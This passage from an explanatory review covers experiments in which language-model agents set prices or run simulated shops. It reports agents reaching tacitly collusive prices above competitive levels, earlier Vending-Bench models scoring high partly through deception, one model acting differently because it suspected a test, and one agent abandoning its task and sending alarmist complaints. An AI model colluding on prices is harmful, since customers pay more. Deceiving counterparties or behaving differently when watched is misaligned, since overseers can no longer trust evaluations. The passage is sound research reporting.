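- P2 invites risky or aggressive experiments for the sake of gathering data. It also reminds the agent that charging less than its competitor usually sells more, and asks it to commit to a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

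Neither prompt mentions collusion or asks the agent to cooperate. The prompts also omit the number of periods, so the agents cannot plan to stop cooperating in the last one.

For each prompt, Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets in which both firms used that prompt, seven at each currency scale (1, 3.2 and 10). They averaged prices over the last 50 of the 300 periods and divided the result by the currency scale.

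Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Under P2, the average price was 1.69 (a price index of about 0.48) and the average profit was 28.6 per firm. Under P1, prices were substantially higher and profits were close to the monopoly level. The difference in prices is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). The evidence for a difference in profits is weaker (p < 0.05), partly because raising prices adds little profit near the monopoly price.

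When the researchers asked new agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, all 20 answers under each prompt were yes. Only P2 included a reminder of this, but the agents could give the answer without it, so missing information does not readily explain the gap. The wording changed the agents' focus more than the information available to them. Plans written under P2 were more likely to discuss experimenting and undercutting, while those written under P1 were more likely to discuss staying within a profitable range.

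This sensitivity to wording counts against reading GPT-4 as a single-minded profit maximiser, but doesn't rule it out. A repeated pricing game has many equilibria, and a small cue could change what two capable agents expect of each other. Fish and colleagues find some support for this in the agents' concern about price wars, since adding this concern to an agent's notes raised its price slightly. However, neither prompt changes demand, costs or the goal, so a shop owner would have little reason to expect one sentence to matter so much.

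The owner could not find this out by asking the model, either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers if it helped them set prices. It answered no, and added that such coordination is illegal and unethical in many places. That answer describes explicit price-fixing reasonably well, but it does not show what happens when two sellers each ask the model for a price.

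### When prices are too high even for a cartel

In some of the P1 markets, average prices ended up above the monopoly price. Customers pay more in these markets, and the firms earn less than they would at the monopoly price of 1.925. If both firms charge 2.00 instead, each loses about 1% of its profit. At 2.10 each earns 31.5, and at 2.35 each earns 22.3, the same as at the Nash price. (These figures are also calculated from the formulas.) Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so P1 firms could charge more than a monopolist in some runs and still make nearly the monopoly profit on average.

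Some agents' plans suggest that they were unaware of the loss. In period 126 of one run, a P1 agent planned to keep its price between $2.32 and $2.33 on the grounds that profit was highest there. These prices only make sense at the smallest currency scale, where the monopoly price is $1.92. If both firms charged $2.32, each would earn 23.6. If the agent alone had cut its price to $1.76, it could have earned 51.0 for at least one period.

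Fear of retaliation can justify a price between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks, because a cut there leaves both firms worse off if the rival matches it. Above the monopoly price, a modest cut makes both firms better off if the rival matches it, so an agent that understood the market would want to lower its price whether or not it expected the rival to follow. Prices that stay above the monopoly level are therefore evidence against perfect profit maximisation, and a more skilful cartel would also avoid them.

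The most likely explanation is that the agents stopped searching too early. They don't know the demand formula, and P1's warning against unprofitable actions may discourage the experiments that would reveal a better price. Another possibility is that the agents anchored on the hint against absurdly high prices, which appears in every prompt and states the most that any customer would pay. That maximum is 2.34 times the monopoly price, or $4.51 at the smallest currency scale, so an agent that charged half of it would set a price of about $2.25. The maximum rises with the currency scale, so comparing the three scales could not show whether agents did this. GPT-4 is unlikely to always price this way, since it succeeded as a single seller, but a rival that keeps changing its own price makes the best price harder to find.

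The Q-learning programs had little chance to make the same mistake, because the highest price on their list was about 1.97, only slightly above the monopoly price. When Calvano and colleagues added higher prices to the list, the programs still didn't settle on the very high ones.

### Noise, unequal firms and mixed agents

The main experiment has two identical firms and no randomness in demand, conditions that real shops do not face. Fish and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time.

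They added noise by drawing the appeal of the outside option at random from −0.05, 0 and 0.05 in each period, and they warned the agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In 21 runs for each prompt, prices and profits remained above the competitive level, and P1 still led to higher prices than P2 (p < 0.001). The noise was mild, since with both firms at the monopoly price it would move each firm's sales only between 34.4 and 38.4 units. Calvano and colleagues tried shocks up to five times as large on their Q-learning programs, and the firms' share of the extra profit fell from 85% to 70%. Nobody has tested GPT-4 with the larger shocks in this experiment, so it may be more or less robust than the Q-learning programs.

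In another set of 12 runs for each prompt, one firm's product had a quality of 2.75 and the other's stayed at 2. Both firms still charged and earned more than at the Nash price, although inequality should make tacit collusion harder because the firms have to settle both how high prices should be and how to divide the profit. The firm with the better product set the higher price and made the larger profit. With fewer runs, the difference between P1 and P2 was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Halving one firm's cost reduced the Q-learning programs' share of the extra profit only from 85% to 76%.

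In one variation, one firm used P1 and the other used P2. Across 21 runs, both firms again set prices and earned profits above competitive levels. The P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent and earned less (p < 0.0001), although it charged less than it would have against another P1 agent. When both firms used the same prompt, P1 earned more than P2. An owner who tested each prompt only against a copy of itself could therefore choose P1 and then earn less than a rival using P2.

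Fish and colleagues report that markets with one language model and one Q-learning program also had prices above the competitive level. Prices can therefore stay high even when two firms use different prompts or different kinds of program.

### A newer model

The main results come from a model that OpenAI released in 2023. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and set it to high reasoning effort. They ran 21 markets, seven at each currency scale.

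The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, corresponding to price indexes of 0.70 and 0.55. The average profit was 27.2 and the median was 29.2, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. Stronger reasoning did not bring the agents back to the competitive price, and a patient profit maximiser would have no reason to set that price.

If both GPT-5.2 firms had charged exactly their average price of 1.79 in every period, each would have earned 32.5, but they averaged 27.2. Their prices must therefore have varied a good deal between runs, between the two firms or from period to period, and this variation lowered their profits. Fish and colleagues did not run P2 with GPT-5.2, so the experiment doesn't show whether the newer model is as sensitive to prompt wording as GPT-4 was.

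### Bidding against each other

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a buyer, in repeated first-price auctions. Two agents bid for an item that is worth the same amount, *v*, to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and a random draw settles ties. If one agent bids well below *v*, the other can bid slightly more, win, and still make a profit. In a single auction, this pushes both bids up to *v*, and neither agent earns anything. If both agents kept their bids low, they would share a profit at the seller's expense, much as two shops can profit at their customers' expense by keeping prices high.

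The auction experiment again used two prompts with the same long-run profit objective. Both encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive bids, and they differed only in which of two true facts they emphasised. A1 included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and so higher profits when the agent wins. A2 included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. The auctions therefore test the effect of emphasis more cleanly than the pricing experiment, in which P1 and P2 also differ in how much they encourage risk-taking.

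Each prompt had 12 runs of 300 auctions, with *v* set to 1, 3.2 or 10. Agents with A2 bid about the full value and earned 0.006*v* on average, while agents with A1 often bid well below it and earned 0.115*v*, about 19 times as much. The bidders' profits come out of the seller's revenue, so the seller received on average about 77% of the item's value under A1 and about 99% under A2. Two bidders who both offered almost nothing would earn about 0.5*v* each, so even the A1 agents left most of the possible gain to the seller.

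## Conditions that raise or lower prices

Fish and colleagues mostly gave both sellers the same model, goal and information. Rival shops are rarely so alike, and a market may have more than two. Other researchers have since varied these conditions to see which ones keep prices high.

Many papers call high prices "collusion", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for prices that settle close together and above the Nash price. It measures only outcomes and makes no claim about how the agents reach them, since customers pay the same either way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word because of its meaning in competition law.

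### Patience

Keppo and colleagues used the same demand formula and costs as Calvano and colleagues. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompts gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a discount factor of 0, meaning that myopic agents should care only about the current period. Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

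The paper's theoretical model assumes that once either firm undercuts a high price, both charge the Nash price forever. The high price lasts only if both firms' discount factors are at least

$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{high}}}{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{Nash}}}$$

where the three profits are what a firm earns in one period by undercutting, by keeping the high price, and at the Nash price. The numerator is the immediate gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus the profit the firm then loses in each later period. If the firm undercuts by the most profitable amount, the threshold is about 0.26 for a price of 1.80, compared with 0.40 for the monopoly price. One impatient firm is enough to end the arrangement.

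Pairs of patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80 (a price index of 0.73), while pairs of myopic agents settled at the Nash price of 1.47. Mixed pairs averaged 1.62 (an index of 0.32). In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the myopic agent at 1.60. The patient agent wrote that 1.65 avoided a price war with an opponent charging about 1.60.

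The theory correctly predicts that prices fall in a mixed pair, but not by how much. A firm with a discount factor of 0 never meets the threshold, so prices should fall to 1.47. Instead, the myopic agent charged 1.60 and its rival charged 1.65. Against that rival, the myopic agent's most profitable price was about 1.55, but charging 1.60 reduced its profit by less than 1%, so it may have stopped searching once it was close. The patient agent gave up more profit. By the demand formula, it earned 26.4 per period, while the myopic agent earned 29.8.

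### What an agent can see

In another set of runs, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The average price fell to 1.58. Keppo and colleagues argue that this happened because a seller who cannot see a price cut cannot punish it, so the rival risks less by undercutting.

One run suggests that the uninformed seller's early guess limited the price at least as much as its inability to punish the other seller. The uninformed seller chose 1.60 in the second round, noting that it had no data on its rival, and stayed there. The informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55.

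Bichler and colleagues found a larger effect in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. The Nash price there is barely above cost. They compared two ways of deploying a language model:

- One agent followed the design of Fish and colleagues. It saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and named one price each period.
- The other agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 periods it assigned probabilities to a list of prices, and the program drew the next 25 prices from them.

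When agents competed against copies of themselves, the first kind kept prices well above cost, while the second kind lowered theirs to the lowest on the list. Nobody had told the second kind to be short-sighted or to compete harder.

Bichler and colleagues then returned to a market with differentiated products and changed one part of the first design at a time, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed high when the agent gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most. When agents had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the opponent, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and could not see those prices. Single runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

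An agent can reach these low prices without understanding competition, because a cautious search that drifts downwards ends at the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple program that mostly repeats its recent prices, favours the profitable ones and is biased against going higher. It matched the second agent's final prices more closely than any other rule they tried.

### Different algorithms in one market

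Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language model with a Q-learning program that had already trained against another Q-learning program. Prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. They conclude that the two kinds of algorithm cannot interpret each other's signals, and suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm from one another.

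The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. These figures cover only the cheaper seller, so they understate the average price. Calvano and colleagues also found that trained Q-learning programs lose most of their extra profit when paired with an unfamiliar Q-learning program, so the low prices may come from pairing a trained program with any kind of unfamiliar program.

Bichler and colleagues tested their summary-reading agent against four standard learning algorithms, in ten runs each. The agent took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting opponents that were still experimenting. When algorithms that learn only from their own profits compete with each other, they need 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price.

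The agents did worse against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such program competed with an agent that followed Fish and colleagues' design, in a market where the seller with the higher price sells nothing. The program stayed a step or two below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent kept its price high for about 200 periods before abandoning that price.

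A much simpler opponent led to the opposite result. This program raised its price by one step after a period with a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without one. From period 3 the language model matched the program's price, so both made sales and the program kept raising its price. By period 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. This was a single run, but it shows that prices can climb to the monopoly level when one seller's pricing rule takes no account of rivals.

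Differences in model size mattered less. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, though it took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. In one run, the larger model changed its price less often and the smaller one began to follow it. Both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so this result is limited evidence of how models from different developers would interact.

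### More sellers

More sellers should make high prices harder to sustain, because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit and can win more customers by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with two to five patient agents and concluded that five could not sustain collusion. They compared every market with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, but as sellers are added, the Nash price falls and the monopoly price rises. The table shows both prices, recalculated from their demand formula.

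| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Percentage above Nash | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Measured against the correct benchmarks, five sellers charged about 15% more than the competitive price, not 3%. Even 15% is a low estimate, because it is based on the lowest price in the final period. The five sellers' prices never converged to within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Prices fell relative to the monopoly price when a fourth and fifth seller entered, as the theory predicts.

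The three-seller result is harder to interpret because the monopoly price, which the agents charged exactly, is a round number, $2.00. The agents may have been colluding or may simply have favored round numbers. One agent said it chose $2.00 to match its competitors' prices, which is consistent with either explanation.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the other sellers will do. The agents' notes support this, since with five sellers they wrote more about tracking competitors and not being undercut. Impatience doesn't explain the decline, because the agents were given a discount factor of 0.95. By the demand formula, sustaining the monopoly price requires only about 0.40 with two sellers and 0.62 with five.

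### Choosing quantities instead of prices

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market price adjusts until buyers take it all. A firm that produces more lowers the price of everything sold, including its own goods, so firms compete less aggressively than they would if they set prices and could win customers from rivals by cutting them. The Nash price therefore stays above cost even when the products are identical.

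In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose both their output and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The price was inversely proportional to total output, so halving output doubled the price. In nine runs with two identical firms, the agents sometimes produced only half their Nash output. Average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash price.

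Three further runs had five firms, with Nash market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above the Nash price. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash output, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its Nash profit.

Deshpande and Jacobson describe the smallest firm as a free rider whose output is too small to disturb the arrangement. It had much to gain from a higher price because its high unit cost left it a small margin. At a Nash price of 1, the largest firm's unit cost is 0.65 and the smallest firm's is 0.95. If the price rises to 1.20, the largest firm's margin grows from 0.35 to 0.55, while the smallest firm's grows fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25. The smallest firm can also double its output with little effect on the price, whereas the price would fall sharply if the largest firm did the same.

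Expanding was therefore the profitable choice for the smallest firm even if it understood nothing about the others' strategy. The larger firms' restraint is more puzzling, because each of them could also have raised its immediate profit by producing more than its Nash output while its rivals held back.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this restraint was strategic because GPT-4 could find the best output in other conditions. It did so in all three runs against a rival that always produced the Nash quantity, and in all three against a program that chose its best response to the previous period. But both rivals are more predictable than another language model. Deshpande and Jacobson also showed that switching both firms to best responses would have brought them to the Nash output in about three steps, but this does not show that GPT-4 knew how to get there and chose not to. They leave open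 whether threats or a kind of implicit trust kept output low.

When best-response programs replaced the two largest of the five firms, prices fell almost to the Nash level. These effects can't be compared in size with those in the pricing experiments, because this market has no monopoly price from which to calculate an index. Buyers spend the same total amount at any price, so producing less always raises joint profit.

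### Prompts tuned for profit

Businesses increasingly let a language model rewrite an agent's instructions based on its results. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tried this with GPT-5.2. Two sellers competed in four markets for 30 periods each. To raise the sellers' combined profit, another model then read the records and revised a page of advice that both sellers shared. The model could not put specific prices or hidden messages in the advice. The cycle ran three times.

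The advice grew more elaborate each time:

- After the first round, it told sellers to think about the gap between their price and the competitors' rather than about a fixed price.
- After the second, it told them to "ratchet" upwards when competitors' prices rose, keeping the same discount.
- After the third, it recommended a clear discount as the usual position, and warned against matching a rival exactly or being the most expensive. It also told sellers to return to a proven price after a couple of weak results.

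Tian interprets this as tacit coordination, because sellers that keep stable discounts can raise their prices together. But most of it is advice a consultant might give a single shop, and the published excerpts contain no instruction to punish a rival for undercutting. Also, two sellers cannot each be cheaper than the other.

The measured effect was small, and total profit did not change significantly. Each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly profit by the third round (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence because there were several rounds and two measures to compare. Prices also became steadier, and this carried over to four new markets. The sellers already charged more than the Nash price before any tuning, so "enables" in the title refers to making high prices more stable, not to causing them.

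The shared advice also limits what the experiment can show about competing firms. Sharing advice resembles a software vendor tuning one product for all its customers. A firm that tuned its own prompt for its own profit might find that undercutting worked better.

### English and Portuguese

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, published by Stanford's computational antitrust project, Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority (CADE) tested whether the language of the prompt affects prices. In their market, a firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1,400 − 200*p* + 100*r* units, each of which costs 2 to make. The Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8.

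Two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents had median prices of 6.80 and 6.20 with English prompts, and 7.10 and 7.00 with a Portuguese translation. Adding a sentence that encouraged the agents to "actively explore" prices for more profit raised both English medians to 7.30 and both Portuguese medians to 8.30.

Neves and Bussmann conclude that language influences the outcome, but they report representative runs rather than averages over many runs, so the differences could be chance. The pattern also reversed when the agents could exchange messages. The Portuguese medians fell to 4.95 and 5.44, below the Nash price, while the English medians were about 6.80. They write that Portuguese did better in that condition too, but their figures contradict this.

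High prices did not guarantee high profits either. The sellers in the first English pair averaged 3,171 and 3,184 per round, less than the 3,200 each would have earned if both had charged the Nash price throughout. Neves and Bussmann count prices above 6 as evidence of tacit collusion, but the sellers in this run gained nothing from them, probably because their prices fluctuated so much.

### Whether the agents optimise profit

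An agent that maximises profit should respond to its discount factor, its information and the number of its rivals. The agents in these experiments usually did, in the direction theory predicts. If an agent's prices also changed with conditions that don't affect profit, such as language, that would count against maximisation without ruling it out, as with Fish and colleagues' two prompts. Prices that make little sense under the agent's own instructions are stronger evidence against it.

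Keppo and colleagues repeated their patience experiment with GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. They also tried telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The profits in the table come from the demand formula and assume that both firms charge the average price. For comparison, each firm earns 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.7 at the monopoly price.

| Pair | Average price | Profit per firm |
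|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 23.9 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 33.3 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| Two patient agents told not to collude | 1.04 | 2.2 |

Keppo and colleagues take these results as support for their earlier ones, because patience again raised prices and mixing patient and myopic agents lowered them. But the patient agents priced so far above the monopoly level that they earned little more than they would have by competing. Pairing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the price to roughly the level a cartel would choose. The profits therefore suggest that mixing the agents, which was supposed to weaken collusion, would have made both sellers richer.

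The myopic agents were told to maximise only their current-period profit, and they earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Either one could have more than tripled its profit immediately by raising its price to 1.33 while the other stayed at 1.05. Sellers can also avoid collusion without pricing barely above cost, since independent sellers would charge 1.47. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated both the instruction to maximise current profit and the instruction to avoid collusion as requests for low prices.

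In one of Neves and Bussmann's runs, an agent failed in a similar way, but by charging too much. Two agents using Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, had median prices of 7.01 and 8.90. The higher-priced agent charged more than the monopoly price in over 90% of rounds and earned 2,208 per round, half as much as its rival. It could have earned about 3,600 by charging 6.25, and 3,200 even if its rival had then returned to the Nash price for good.

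GPT-4 succeeded against predictable rivals in the Cournot market, which shows that a profit objective can guide an agent to the best choice when the problem doesn't change. When the rival is also adapting, agents still respond to profit, but the wording of the prompt and the form of the price history strongly affect the price at which they stop searching. A high price in such a market is therefore weak evidence that the agent has worked out the most profitable price.

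## Staying coherent while running a simulated business for a year

The pricing agents in the previous sections made one decision per period and received an up-to-date record each time. An agent that runs a whole business also has to find suppliers, remember what it has ordered and notice when the goods arrive, and a mistake in any of these can spoil the following weeks. Backlund and Petersson (2025) built a simulated vending machine business, *Vending-Bench*, to measure long-term coherence, which here means keeping facts, plans and commitments consistent over thousands of steps. They chose a vending machine because every part of the job is easy, so when an agent fails, the length of the task is a likely cause.

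### A vending machine in 2025

The agent began with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. Its machine had 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, check its storage and balance, and wait for the next day. A sub-agent stood in for a person at the machine, stocking the slots, setting prices and collecting the cash on the agent's instructions. Each tool use took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

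GPT-4o played the wholesalers, basing its replies on real information about the companies the agent emailed. It also gave every product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The program used these figures to calculate each day's sales, adjusting for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods in the machine, and adding random noise.

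The agent had only the latest 30,000 tokens in its context, but it could save information in a scratchpad and two kinds of database. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth (cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock). The table gives some results, rounded to the nearest dollar.

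| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs but sold nothing in its worst. In its best run, it tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. Even then, it tended to order new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it already had in storage.

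The human figure comes from one person who played for five hours without prior knowledge of the task. That person got through 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest run lasted 222, so the totals are not directly comparable. The person's place at the top of the "lowest net worth" column also means little, because their only run counts as both their best and their worst. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. That is plausible, but Backlund and Petersson did not test it.

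### How a late delivery ended a business

Most of the failures began the same way. When an agent placed an order, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were in storage and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported an error. The agent took the error as a sign of some larger problem and tried to solve that, when it only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery or check its storage again later.

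In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also wrongly believed that the run would end after ten days without sales. The actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. As the supposed deadline approached, the agent searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to unnamed executives about the coming collapse and then announced that it had closed the business. The announcement did not stop the simulation from charging $2 a day. The agent took the charge for theft and wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report a "cyber financial crime".

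Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the program told it to continue its mission. It replied that the business was dead, and later it wrote mock legal notices and a declaration about the laws of physics. By its own count it had lost $24, or 12 days of fees. The remaining $476 would have covered the fee for another 238 days.

A small factual error triggered this, but what followed resembles a certain kind of human writing more than forgetting. By this point the model's context was mostly the agent's own letters about a ruined business, which probably made another such letter more likely. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure and began writing a story about its own despair. It recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine.

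### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's context filled up with the day on which it stopped making sales. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full after 51 days, but it kept making sales until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its context was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger contexts.

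These results are good evidence that a growing context was not the only cause, but weaker evidence that forgetting played no part. Once the context was full, new text replaced the oldest text, and for seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average only after this had begun. The correlation is based on nine averages, too few to show whether forgetting contributed. But an agent can misread a delivery date without forgetting anything, and the agents made little use of their memory tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never reread one.

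Another variation bears on whether the agents were pursuing profit. Removing the daily fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales, although the change should only help a business. Without the fee, the agent seemed to get stuck waiting day after day. An agent pursuing only profit would have no reason to work less because its costs had fallen.

### Vending-Bench 2

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the simulation with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. It keeps the $500 and the $2 daily fee, but a run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one thing and deliver another. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard gives each model's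 average over five runs.

Andon Labs tells the agent in the prompt that "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so unsold stock counts for nothing. Scores from the original simulation are therefore not comparable with the new ones. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, so some of the improvement since early 2025 may be due to the scaffold.

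The best average balance has roughly tripled in a year.

| Model | Date | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By November 2026 | $16,484 |

Some of these records are less clear. Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, while the leaderboard gives a spread of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports the latest figure, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than Astra's spread. But the overall rise is much too large for chance to explain.

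Andon Labs attributes the best results to using tools at a steady rate all year and buying at good prices, which the leading models do by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. Some earlier models bought badly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too readily, paid one that had already gone out of business, and bought soda at $2.40 a can. An agent can stay coherent all year and still lose money this way, so the balance depends on bargaining and judgement as well as coherence.

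Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave each new model six runs. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, well below Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 is listed at $5,422. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and running it for the simulated year cost $104 in provider fees, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra. The Grok models improved most, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

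Better behaviour may partly explain the Claude models' decline. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessors but worse at the task, because it used less of the deception that had accompanied earlier high scores. However, GPT-6 Astra reached a high balance, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged $9,628 and placed 12th, spent the year suspecting that it was being tested. It recalled from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the result, and the model's memory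 was also poor. The suspicion was correct, and a score earned under it may not predict how the model would run a shop it believed was real.

### The $63,000 human

Discussions of Vending-Bench 2 often compare these balances with a human figure of about $63,000. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the leaderboard, this is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year. It is not the balance of a person who started with $500 and played through the year. Epoch AI nevertheless treats it as a measured result when it concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

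Earning $63,000 in a year requires an average of about $173 a day, while Gemini 4 Carbon gained about $44 a day. The estimate suggests that a better player could earn much more in the simulation, but it does not show that a person would. A person, like a model, would have to learn which products sell and which suppliers cheat, and would have little to invest in the first weeks. The only person in the original experiment finished with $844, though in a shorter run under different rules.

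### Three people and 48 online shops

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people who had done the same task. The agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 products whose details and daily demand came from the Chinese wholesale marketplace 1688. The shop held no stock. When a customer placed an order, the simulation immediately used the shop's cash to buy the item from a supplier, but the customer's money arrived only after delivery and a further delay. A growing shop could therefore run short of cash even when every order was profitable.

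For each product the agent listed, the program calculated the expected number of orders per hour as

$$\lambda = D \cdot w \cdot r \cdot \ell \cdot \left(\frac{p}{p^{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\epsilon}$$

where *D* is the product's real demand on that day, *w* is the share of it that falls in that hour, *r* depends on the shop's rating, *p* is the agent's price, *p*ʳᵉᶠ is a reference price and *ε* is the price elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, for example, charging 10% more than the reference price would reduce orders by about 17%. The remaining factor, *ℓ*, is the listing's exposure to customers. It rises while a listing is new and then declines with age, so a shopkeeper who stops adding products gradually loses sales.

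Each run began with RMB 2,000 in cash, a deposit of RMB 1,000 and room for 50 listings. The agent could act every 12 simulated hours. Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times each in two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct was a minimal loop around the shop's 26 tools, while Hermes added planning, code execution and memory that lasts between calls. Three people who had never run an online shop also took part, as did a simple rule-based program.

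| Operator | Mean final net assets (RMB) | Orders | Use of shop tools in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 32% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 11% |
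| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 31% |

The last column is the share of the agent's chances to act in which it used at least one shop tool, over the 30 days when that share was lowest.

The best combination of model and scaffold earned 27.3% of the human average, and six of the 16 combinations did worse than the fixed rules. The 27.3% figure may slightly overstate the models' ability, because it is the highest of 16 averages and its three runs varied widely. The human average comes from only three people, but they had no experience in the trade and still earned, on average, more than three times as much as the best combination.

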